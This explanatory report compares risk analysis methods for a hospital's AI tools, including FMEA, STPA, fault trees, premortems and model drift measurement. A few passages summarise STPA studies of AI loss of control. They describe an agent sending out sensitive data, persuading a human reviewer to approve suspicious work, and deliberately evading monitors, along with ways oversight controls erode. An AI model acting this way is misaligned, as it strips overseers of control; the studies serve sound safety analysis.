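*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) separates intentional failures from unintentional ones. Past frequency is a reasonable guide only to unintentional failures, because attackers do not act at a steady rate. Someone who wants to change a dosing table can wait for a holiday weekend, when a single pharmacist is on duty and the hospital is least likely to notice. A detection score based on an ordinary weekday is therefore too optimistic. An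 attacker who succeeds once may also repeat the attack the next day.

For these rows, the team should ask how hard the attack would be. Three pharmacists and the contractor can edit the library without approval, so an attacker would need only one stolen password. Those facts make an occurrence score of 1 hard to defend, even if no attack has been recorded.

New systems have no history of failures, and Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the method, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, that the analysis becomes speculative without one. A short trial helps less than it may seem to. If the assistant's true rate of harmful errors were one in 200, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of answering 600 questions without a harmful error. Provider A also replaces its model every few weeks, so the hospital may be collecting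 evidence about a model it no longer uses. Drift creates a similar problem. Mishra and colleagues note that AI models can age much faster than traditional systems, so an occurrence score for the alert model needs an expiry date.

Even a long record can mislead if it contains only a count of failures. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode. The companies ranked differently by total events than by events per mile. Similarly, if the assistant gives ten wrong answers, the hospital can't judge its error rate without knowing how many questions doctors asked. Where the team has no sound basis for a score, it should write "unknown" and treat any row with a severity of 9 or 10 as needing attention. The team could also replace the ranks with estimated probabilities, but it would need evidence for those estimates.

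### How far separate teams agree

FMEA may not be reliable, because two competent teams can find quite different failures in the same process. In 2009, two teams from hospitals in one English National Health Service trust separately analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. They divided the process into the same five main steps, and each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that the teams would have set different priorities.

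Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were doses staff had failed to give, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. How often the teams expected a failure also had little relation to how often staff reported it. Because staff do not report every incident, the reports are a poor measure of true frequency, but they are much better evidence that the lists had gaps.

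People also disagree when they score the same list. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study at a British radiotherapy centre, staff individually scored 34 failures. For half of the failures, the scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points out of ten. The staff then met, agreed on final scores, removed two failures from the list and added four.

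Meetings like this produce agreement, but they do not show that the agreed score is right, since the most forceful person may have swayed the others. There is little evidence on what does improve reliability, but the studies support some sensible habits, such as having people list failures separately before they meet. Two teams with 17 failures in common would have a combined list of 83. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, a hospital in Singapore that was planning a home dialysis service and one in London with decades of experience in home dialysis each did their own analysis before adjusting the results together.

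Keeping the same scorers throughout can also help. One participant in a British interview study, quoted in Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, said that scores "change dramatically" when the people change halfway. Written examples for each score would help too. For occurrence, "about once a month" leaves less room for interpretation than "fairly often". Shebl and colleagues recommend using sources beyond the team's own experience, so the team should also check its list against incident reports and show it to colleagues who were not in the room.

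The hospital should keep the individual scores as well as the agreed ones. If the nurse gave the unanswered alert an occurrence score of 9 and the IT engineer gave it a 2, they probably know different things about the wards, and it is worth finding out what. The hospital should not compare its RPNs with another hospital's. In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026) combined ten analyses into a shared database of 419 failures, but they show users only the severity scores because the data on occurrence and detection were too limited and inconsistent.

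### FMEAs drafted by language models

Thorough analysis takes time that hospitals often lack. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, where staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven because the participants had no time. A language model that could write the first draft of an analysis would therefore be useful.

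Language models seem able to add to a list of possible failures. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four models to analyse a system that plans radiotherapy automatically. An earlier analysis by experts had found 290 possible failures. The models suggested 190 more, and after removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, the team kept 79 that no earlier analysis had contained. The three most serious all concerned responsibility, such as staff skipping a check because they assume the software has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found such risks plausible. However, the study had no second human team for comparison, and fresh experts might also have found many new failures, given how little the two antibiotic teams' lists overlapped.

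The models were much worse at scoring. Their average risk priority number was 110, against 36 from the experts. The team inflated this gap somewhat by keeping the highest score whenever several models suggested the same failure. More tellingly, the models agreed with the experts on which of two failures was riskier about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports better results for cars. The models drafted whole tables from system diagrams, identified signals and components with 92% accuracy, and matched an expert reference on 70% to 90% of scores. Familiar car parts with established scoring tables are probably easier to analyse than a new hospital workflow. Poor diagrams made the results much worse, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure.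 This last weakness matters for the hospital because the backup copy has no control.

A larger test agrees with the radiotherapy study. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazard analysis for cars, a method closely related to FMEA that starts from a malfunction and identifies who could get hurt. The test used 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed, all involving a car that accelerates when it should not. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but they did badly at reproducing the engineers' chain of events, often leaving out important details of the situation. On the final risk class, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

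Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the classification worse. The share of cases they wrongly placed in the class with no special safety requirements rose from 15% to 41%. A written explanation therefore does not guarantee a sound score, though it may make a reviewer more willing to accept the score.

Models can also back plausible advice with invented material. Sarchosoglou and colleagues checked seven answers from an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The suggested precautions were plausible, but all seven answers contained invented material, most often citations of sections of a guideline that did not contain what the assistant attributed to them.

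Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so some of the weaknesses may have shrunk. For now, the hospital's team would do best to write its own list first, then give a model the list and the map and ask what is missing. People should do the scoring without looking at the model's numbers, as Nair's team did, and check every reference they intend to rely on.

### What a table of single failures leaves out

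Even a perfect team using FMEA would miss some failures, because each row starts with one component failing. Barsalou notes that the method does not consider failures that need several events at once. The hospital's table has a row for an outdated backup and could have another for a pharmacist who is off sick, but it has no row for the night when the main library goes down, the backup is a year old and nobody is there to spot the wrong dose. The table also doesn't show when two rows share a cause. For example, a single change to the hospital's password system could stop the nightly copying and lock nurses out of their phones.

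Younus and colleagues add that the method tends to overlook interactions between components and problems where one team's work meets another's. Pan and colleagues' extra levels help by prompting the team to write rows about handoffs. But the team can only write a row about an interaction someone already suspects, and some interactions cause harm without any component failing. Suppose the alert model correctly scores a patient as stable at noon, and the scheduler correctly moves the patient to a ward where nurses take readings less often. The patient gets worse at two o'clock, but the next reading is at six. Every component did its job, so the table has no row for this failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find such cases.

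## Finding failures that arise between components

Engineers have seen many accidents like the noon-to-six case, in which every part did its job but the system still failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software treated it as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

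Google found a similar flaw in Google Maps before it caused an incident. An outside company sends Google updated lists of closed roads. The software compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the differences to the map. Suppose the instruction to close 25th Street gets lost on the way. The street is also on the next list, so the software finds no difference and never resends the instruction, and the map keeps showing the street as open. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, stress that every component operated as designed. The lost message is a small, routine fault, but its effect is permanent because the software compares each new list with the previous list instead of with the map.

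Analysts who study a system part by part assume that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and that no effect feeds back into its cause. Leveson and Thomas argue that these assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical equipment but often fail for systems that depend on software. They also fail in the hospital, because the alert model's scores and the patient's ward affect each other.

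### STPA in four steps

In STPA, analysts treat an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of component failures. The hospital's team starts with the bed manager's decision to place a patient on a quiet ward, based on the scheduler's proposals. Nurses there take readings every six hours (an invented figure). The alert model still calculates a score every 15 minutes, but it reuses the last reading until a new one arrives.

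Step 1 is to name the losses and hazards. Here the loss is serious harm from late treatment, and the hazard is a patient deteriorating without any staff knowing. Leveson and Thomas advise describing a hazard as a state of the whole system, without naming a component. "The alert model drifts" would be a poor hazard because it is only one possible cause, and writing it down at this stage would confine the search to the model. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which hides the condition the team wants to prevent. The team then reverses the hazard to get a constraint, which is that staff must know when a patient is deteriorating. A second constraint is that if nobody knows, something must reveal the deterioration while treatment can still help.

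Step 2 is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. The hospital's loop has five elements:

- Controller: the bed manager.
- Control action: placing a patient on the quiet ward.
- Controlled process: the patient's care, including how often nurses take readings.
- Feedback: the risk score.
- Process model: the bed manager's belief about the patient, in this case that the patient is stable.

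The hospital's earlier data-flow map shows what moves between systems but does not distinguish instructions from feedback. A control structure does, and it is usually smaller. According to Holthaus in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. In one with only four boxes, the engineers saw at once that a controller was not getting the information it needed for its decisions. The hospital's loop has a similar problem because the control action weakens its own feedback. Once the patient is on the quiet ward, the bed manager sees as many scores as before, but they contain much less information.

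Step 3 is to list the unsafe control actions. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, and the team considers each in turn.

| How the action is unsafe | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Not given | The bed manager does not move a stable patient to the quiet ward when a sicker patient needs the monitored bed |
| Given wrongly | The bed manager moves a patient who is stable now but could deteriorate within six hours |
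| Wrong time | The bed manager moves a patient before the results of an urgent blood test arrive |
| Wrong duration | The bed manager leaves a patient on the quiet ward after the patient starts to deteriorate |

Each entry names the controller, the action and the circumstances, and the team notes which hazard it could lead to. The circumstances are essential because moving someone to a quiet ward is usually safe. The second entry describes the patient from the noon-to-six example. The FMEA had no row for this case, but the team finds it here by considering when a correct-looking move would be dangerous.

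Step 4 is to build loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or why a safe one might not work. Google's engineers look in four places. For the patient left too long on the quiet ward, these give:

1. The feedback is right, but the controller decides wrongly. The score rises, but the bed manager assumes that the ward's nurses will ask for a monitored bed if the patient needs one.
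2. The feedback is wrong or missing. The patient deteriorates at two o'clock, but the model keeps producing a reassuring score from the noon reading.
3. The controller gives the right instruction, but it does not arrive. The bed manager orders a move to a monitored bed, but the request waits behind routine moves in the porters' queue.
4. The instruction arrives, but the process does not respond as it should. The patient reaches the monitored bed, but nobody connects the monitor.

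A more accurate alert model would not prevent any of these. It would help to show the age of the oldest reading beside every score, and to set the interval between readings by the patient's condition instead of the ward. The team finds scenarios by interviewing the people who do the work, with pointed questions such as "Why would you leave a patient there when you can see that the score is rising?" Klein and colleagues worked through a similar question about engineers who fail to undo a faulty software release. One possible answer was that two teams shared the duty and each thought the other was handling it.

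### How well STPA works

A 2021 outage at Google shows why feedback deserves so much attention. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer received usage figures for one critical service that were far too low and, as designed, calculated a much smaller quota. It delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of it, and the change caused a significant outage when it took effect. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), Google explains that engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program adjusted quotas but understood less about the usage figures behind its decisions.

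*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that in Google's first trial of the method, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Google has since spent weeks of engineers' time analysing each of several of its most complex systems, and has found hundreds of scenarios. For the road-closure flaw, Klein and colleagues put the engineering time at 26 hours at the design stage, compared with months once the system was in use.

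These are good signs that STPA finds real defects, but the people reporting them use and promote the method, and "would likely have prevented" is a judgement in hindsight. None of the accounts includes a second team that spent the same hours on another method, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from STPA and how much from giving careful engineers time to look. Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim, that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But Leveson created the method, Thomas teaches it, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

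STPA is also hard to learn. About half of the people who registered for Google's first three-day workshop turned up, and Holthaus reports that most of those who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. A hospital would probably need an experienced facilitator, but it could still start with a small analysis. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a training programme on generative AI that took two facilitators and the programme's owner about 50 hours in total over four months. The presenters called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

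### STPA applied to frontier AI

Researchers have also started using STPA on the most capable AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

Mylius analysed an imagined AI company that lets a language-model agent run research experiments on sensitive code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The analysis built on another team's sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius focused on one of six losses, the loss of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then chose four of the resulting unsafe control actions and worked out how each could happen.

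Several of the causes were organisational. Staff might detect a theft in progress but delay the shutdown because an important project was unfinished, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. A human reviewer might approve suspicious work because the agent was persuasive. Another cause was missing feedback: the software orders the agent's memory cleared, but nothing confirms that it was. An evaluation of the model alone would find none of these. However, the safety-case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test of the method. Mylius does not claim that other structured methods would have missed the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system.

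In June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combined STPA with two related methods. The researchers modelled a typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They had no inside access, so they built the model from published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents.

They first treated the published frameworks as early design documents and looked for missing parts. The frameworks described four kinds of control, including the authority to pause or restrict the agent, without naming anyone to exercise them. The frameworks named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may have filled them internally.

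The researchers then used STPA to find ways a correct instruction could come too late. A safety team might not order the agent to stop until it had done damage, because the company's decision process was slow or the warning was waiting in a queue.

The final analysis used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which analysts assume that every control works and consider whether ordinary variation could still combine to cause harm. It identified four patterns. In the first, staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but all of them weaken the controls, so their effects add up. In the second, the company upgrades the model overnight while its monitoring is still set up for the old one. In the third, staff gradually come to judge the agent's later work against its own earlier code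 and tests. In the fourth, reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation.

The second pattern could easily occur at the hospital, where IT staff check the guideline assistant with ten test questions after each gateway update but not when Provider A changes its model. The researchers have not shown that any of the patterns occurs in a real AI company. They also did not rank their findings, because public documents contain too little data. They expect that other analysts would draw the system differently. FRAM is also limited here because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best, and an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would break that assumption.

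A language model generated the first list of loss scenarios for this study. Using one could make STPA cheaper, but it adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. The hazards found include an unlogged model call and a report released with unresolved errors. If the hospital uses such a tool, it should record the model version and instructions behind each result.

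### A fault tree for a patient whom nobody sees in time

STPA produces a broad list of scenarios. For one event that matters enough, the team may also want to know exactly which combinations of faults would cause it, and a fault tree can provide this. The team writes the event at the top and decides at each branch whether every cause below must be present ("all") or whether one is enough ("any"). This is a small invented tree for the hospital, with a letter for each basic fault:

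- A deteriorating patient is not seen in time (all)
  - No alert gets through (any)
    - D: the alert model scores the patient too low
    - O: the model is using an old reading
    - The alert reaches nobody (all)
      - P: the nurse's phone is charging
      - S: the ward is short of staff, so the ward manager is too busy to answer the second alert
  - The nurse's round does not reveal the problem (any)
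    - S: the ward is short of staff, so the round is late
    - N: the nurse sees the patient but does not notice the change

A cut set is any combination of basic faults that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one fault would make it insufficient. To find the minimal cut sets, the team writes the tree as a formula, with a plus sign for "or" and a multiplication sign for "and":

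Top event = (D + O + P × S) × (S + N)

Multiplying out the brackets gives six combinations:

D × S + D × N + O × S + O × N + P × S × S + P × S × N

Two of them simplify. P × S × S is the same as P × S, because one staff shortage is still one shortage even if it does harm in two places. P × S × N is unnecessary, because P × S is already enough without N. Five minimal cut sets remain:

- the model scores the patient too low, and the ward is short of staff (D, S);
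- the model scores the patient too low, and the nurse does not notice the change (D, N);
- the model uses an old reading, and the ward is short of staff (O, S);
- the model uses an old reading, and the nurse does not notice the change (O, N);
- the nurse's phone is charging, and the ward is short of staff (P, S).

No single fault is enough, which is reassuring, but the last combination is more dangerous than it looks in the tree. For an alert to go unanswered and the patient to remain unseen, the nurse's phone, the ward manager and the round must all fail, and one staff shortage accounts for two of those failures. The shortage also appears in three of the five cut sets, so sending unanswered alerts to someone outside the ward would be a sensible change. That would remove the last cut set, or at least make it depend on a third fault.

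The tree needs one more correction for the quiet ward. An old reading is normal there for most of the six hours, so either a staff shortage or an inattentive nurse would be enough on its own. It helps to do the STPA first, because a team that looked only for broken parts might have left O out of the tree.

Fault trees work poorly for gradual change because they treat each fault as either present or absent, while the alert model may get slightly worse every month. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejected them partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. The cut sets also do not show how likely each combination is, which requires probabilities and often an event tree.

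### Premortems

People sometimes keep quiet about a risk because they do not want to seem negative, so it never gets into the diagram. A premortem is a short meeting that makes it easier to speak up, by asking everyone to explain why the project has failed as if it already had. For the guideline assistant, the leader might say: "It is a year from now. We have switched the assistant off because it contributed to a patient's death. What happened?" Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons. An IT engineer might write that the only person who understood the gateway had left, and a doctor might write that nobody opened the references any more. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have read them all, and the team decides what to change in the plan.

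In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Writers on premortems often repeat that imagining a failure has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but, as Collins explains in *The premortem*, the experiment measured how many reasons people gave, not how many were correct. A longer list is useful when a team is looking for risks, but some of the extra reasons may be wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 article on the premortem cites no research besides this experiment, and Collins describes the academic literature on the method as thin.

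Later work supports premortems as a way to list possible failures, but there is less evidence that teams act on the lists. The Energy Facility Contractors Group, an association of companies that run US government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at a nuclear site in South Carolina. Its *Premortem Best Practices* credits the method with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, each designing a video game. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their designs.

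*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports another side effect. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. The hospital can compensate by asking everyone for at least one cause of the failure that their own department could have prevented. Before the meeting ends, it should also write down which part of the plan will change.

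### How a past incident could have gone worse

Organisations usually study an accident to stop it from happening again. In a downward counterfactual analysis, they also consider worse versions that could plausibly have happened. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) proposes this for AI incidents, concentrating on versions above a chosen level of harm, such as those that could kill someone. The analyst starts with the facts, identifies what limited the damage, and changes one of those things at a time.

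On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Its Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks, and the update contained new detection rules. One rule referred to a 21st piece of input when the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the update because of a bug. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

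The damage was enormous, but several things limited it. Changing them gives three worse versions:

- The update goes out in the afternoon in Europe and the morning in the eastern United States. In reality it went out shortly after four in the morning, Greenwich time, when many computers in both places were off and so missed it.
- The computers crash a day after receiving the update. CrowdStrike sees no problem during the first 78 minutes, and almost every customer's computers install the faulty rules.
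- An attacker gains control of the update system. Because Falcon has such deep access to each computer, the attacker could steal or erase data on a similar scale.

The second version is the most useful for improving controls. CrowdStrike could withdraw the update quickly because the computers crashed at once. Sending it to a small group of customers first would have caught the actual fault, but it would catch a delayed fault only if the company waited long enough before sending the update to everyone else. Customers who had chosen to run an older version of Falcon were still affected, because that choice did not apply to detection rules. This gives the hospital a reason to check which changes a supplier's "delayed updates" setting covers.

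The same reasoning applies when Provider A changes its language model, or when the contractor edits the prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant receives with every question. Either change could reach all the hospital's doctors at once. The assistant would probably keep running, but it might start leaving out warnings about kidney disease while doctors still got fluent answers with references. Such a decline can be hard to trace even when users complain, as with the Claude Code bug. The hospital could ask the assistant the same test questions every day, whether or not it knows of an update, and require the contractor to try prompt changes on one ward first.

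The comparison with CrowdStrike breaks down in several ways:

- The faulty rules crashed computers in the same way everywhere, so a small trial would have revealed the problem. A model change may affect only rare questions, and a trial on one ward could easily miss it.
- A provider can switch a hosted model back centrally, without anyone repairing computers by hand. But the hospital cannot do this itself, and switching back does not undo a prescription that a doctor has already written.
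- Falcon could stop a computer without anyone's approval, whereas the assistant only gives advice. A doctor may notice a wrong answer, though this protection weakens as doctors come to trust the assistant.

This method also needs an incident to start from. Aliman and colleagues warn that records of past incidents cannot predict new kinds of attack or error. Their counterfactuals widen the search around known events but would still miss a completely new failure.

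### Whether some accidents are impossible to foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no amount of analysis will be enough to anticipate every failure. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop or improvise. Small faults will sometimes combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one brings new interactions.

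Perrow also saw a conflict in how people should run such systems. Complexity requires workers on the spot who are free to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures. An organisation would struggle to provide both. Perrow concluded that society should abandon the most dangerous technologies, including nuclear power.

Leveson agrees that harmful interactions are the central problem but disagrees that people can't foresee them. In Leveson's view, the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its designers omitted a requirement they could have included. According to Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson considers it dangerous to rely on workers adapting to unexpected problems, because a system that depends on this has hazards its designers have not controlled properly. Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complex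 systems working, reply that such adaptation is unavoidable and usually makes the system safer, but that investigators tend to notice it only when it contributes to an accident.

Research on high-reliability organisations gives a different answer from Perrow's. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. Their staff trained constantly, reported small errors and checked one another's work. They also dealt with the conflict over control by following the hierarchy in normal times and letting whoever had the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. These studies show that good organisation can keep accidents rare for long periods. Perrow claimed only that accidents would happen eventually, so the studies do not refute him, and a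 good record may also be partly due to luck.

Part of the disagreement is about whether an interaction was impossible to foresee or merely unforeseen. The problem with the noon-to-six patient was merely unforeseen, because a diagram with five elements was enough to reveal it. Perrow could still answer that a real hospital has thousands of such loops and nobody will draw them all. This seems right, and it is a good reason to loosen the coupling as well as analyse it. For example, the hospital can keep a few monitored beds free and continue to require a bed manager's approval for each move. But slack helps only if people know when to use it. Google's rightsizer allowed several weeks to stop a harmful change, but the change went ahead because nobody knew about it.

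### Which method to use

The hospital does not have to use every method on every system. A premortem takes little effort and is a good way to begin. STPA is worth the extra effort for decisions such as bed placement, where the result of an action changes the information that comes back. Fault trees are best reserved for the few events that the hospital most needs to prevent.

| What the team wants to know | Method | Main limitation |
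|---|---|---|
| How could each component fail? | FMEA | Misses harm that occurs when no component has failed |
| Could a normal instruction or poor feedback cause harm? | STPA | Takes training and time |
| Could controls weaken through everyday use? | FRAM | Requires observation of how people really work |
| Which combinations of faults would cause this event? | Fault tree | Handles gradual change poorly |
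| What are people worried about but not saying? | Premortem | Produces a list that the team may not act on |
| How much worse could a past incident have been? | Downward counterfactual analysis | Starts only from incidents that have happened |

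## Estimating how fast a model will degrade and noticing when it does

In its FMEA, the hospital's team guessed an occurrence score of 6 out of 10 for drift in the alert model. The team can replace part of that guess with a measurement by using old patient records to check how quickly a model trained in an earlier year would have gone out of date. Old records cannot show every future change, so the hospital also needs ways to notice drift once the model is in use.

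### Four kinds of change

Statisticians write x for the information a model receives, such as pulse and oxygen level, and y for the outcome it predicts, here whether the patient deteriorates. P(x) is how common each pattern of inputs is, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes changes in each of the three. A supplier's change to the model is a fourth kind.

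- The inputs change, P(x). The hospital takes over a clinic for older people. More patients have long-term illnesses, but a patient with given readings is as likely to deteriorate as before.
- The outcome rate changes, P(y). In a bad influenza season 8% of patients deteriorate instead of 5%, although those who do show the usual signs.
- The relation changes, P(y|x). A new anti-clotting drug protects many patients with worrying readings but causes bleeding in a few whose readings look normal.
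- The model changes. Provider A replaces the language model behind the guideline assistant and keeps the old name. The questions and guidelines are the same, but the answers differ.

Real events often combine several of these changes. The new oxygen sensors read slightly high, which changes P(x). They also change P(y|x), because a reading of 95 now comes from a patient who would have shown 94 on the old sensor and is a little sicker than the model assumes.

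Different kinds of change damage a model in different ways. The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will deteriorate. A change in the outcome rate can ruin calibration and leave the AUC almost unchanged, while a change in P(y|x) can ruin both.

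### Forecasting decay from old records

Before launch, a developer can estimate how fast a model will degrade by training it only on records up to some past date and testing it on each later period. The developer then moves the date forward and repeats the process. The results form a matrix, such as this invented one, which gives the AUC of the alert model.

| Trained on records through | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
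|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2023 | – | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2024 | – | – | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 0.82 |

The diagonal cells show each model's AUC on patients from its last training year whom the developer left out of training. These four cells average 0.82, the cells one year later average 0.80, those two years later average 0.78, and the only three-year cell is 0.75. These four numbers plotted against elapsed time form the decay curve. If the hospital needs an AUC of at least 0.78, the model should last about two years, although the end of the curve depends on very few cells.

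Some years are harder to predict than others, so a lower score along a row can mean either that the model has aged or that the year was hard. Reading down a column avoids this problem, because every model in it is tested on the same patients. On the 2025 patients, the model from 2022 scores 0.75 and a newly trained one scores 0.82. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses such a gap as a share of the new model's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50. Here the share is (0.82 − 0.75) ÷ (0.82 − 0.50), or 22%.

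They applied this measure to models that predict suicide attempts from the records of a large Massachusetts hospital group. Models trained on all the records up to a given year lost 5% of their advantage after two years and 12% after eight. Models trained on a single year's records lost more than 17% after eight years. A method the researchers designed to withstand drift lost 2.6% and 7.7%.

The hospital cannot fill in the whole matrix for its alert model, because the supplier holds the training data. It can ask the supplier for the matrix, and it can fill in one row itself by running the finished model on its own old records, quarter by quarter, from the date the training data ended. The records should come from before staff saw the model's scores, since their response to an alert can change the outcome. Even a full matrix is a reliable guide only if the future brings the same sorts of change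 as the past. For example, a matrix that ended in 2019 would not have covered a pandemic.

### Fast, slow and negative decay in one experiment

Holzinger and Colletti filled in such matrices in *Drift Happens* (July 2026) for about 20 model designs on each of three tasks. The first was to tell male from female students in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The second was to predict star ratings from the text of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the third was to sort scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. For each cut-off date, they trained the models on all the data up to that date and tested them on every period.

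On the portraits, the convolutional networks, which are good at picking out local details, lost accuracy quickly. The two best classified about 93% of portraits correctly from the period they were trained on, but only about 79% of later ones. The smallest network of the simplest design fell only from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti explain that the details that best separate the two groups in one period, such as hairstyles, are also the first to go out of date.

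Decay was much smaller on the papers. Most designs started with an AUC of 97% to 98% and lost about three points. All of them relied on language models whose earlier training already covered the subjects' vocabulary, so little could go out of date. On the reviews, the average squared error rose by 0.04 to 0.13 from starting values of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

Performance sometimes improved on later portraits. Convolutional networks trained on portraits through 1944 lost about 17 points on later years, but those trained through 1978 gained about five. Most models trained through 2012 also did better on 2013, the only later year in the data. The most likely explanation is that the later portraits were easier to classify, a problem that reading down a column avoids.

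Which models held up best also depended on the task. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, was the steadiest on the reviews but lost 6.5 points on the papers, about twice as much as most models.

Holzinger and Colletti advise buyers to consider durability as well as accuracy at launch. This is sensible, but a model that degrades slowly is of little use if it performs poorly from the start. The convolutional networks degraded fast but were still, on average, the most accurate models on later portraits. The hospital should therefore compare how well it can expect each model to perform between updates, not how fast each one degrades. The experiment included no medical records and no formal significance tests, so its numbers do not apply to the alert model.

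*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) found an even wider range in an earlier experiment with text. Over five years, a model that guessed politicians' parties from their tweets lost as much as 40 points on a 100-point measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while one that predicted restaurant ratings lost as little as one point.

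### Measured decay in health care

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than five million people. It estimates each veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and several programmes treat the top 10% of scores as high risk. They took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked the outcome the following March, which gave them 27.8 million observations. They used the same formula throughout, fitted to records from 2016.

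The share of the model's flagged veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponded to 18,288 more false alarms. The AUC stayed stable, but the predicted risks became inaccurate for the patients at highest risk. No measure changed significantly between 2016 and 2018.

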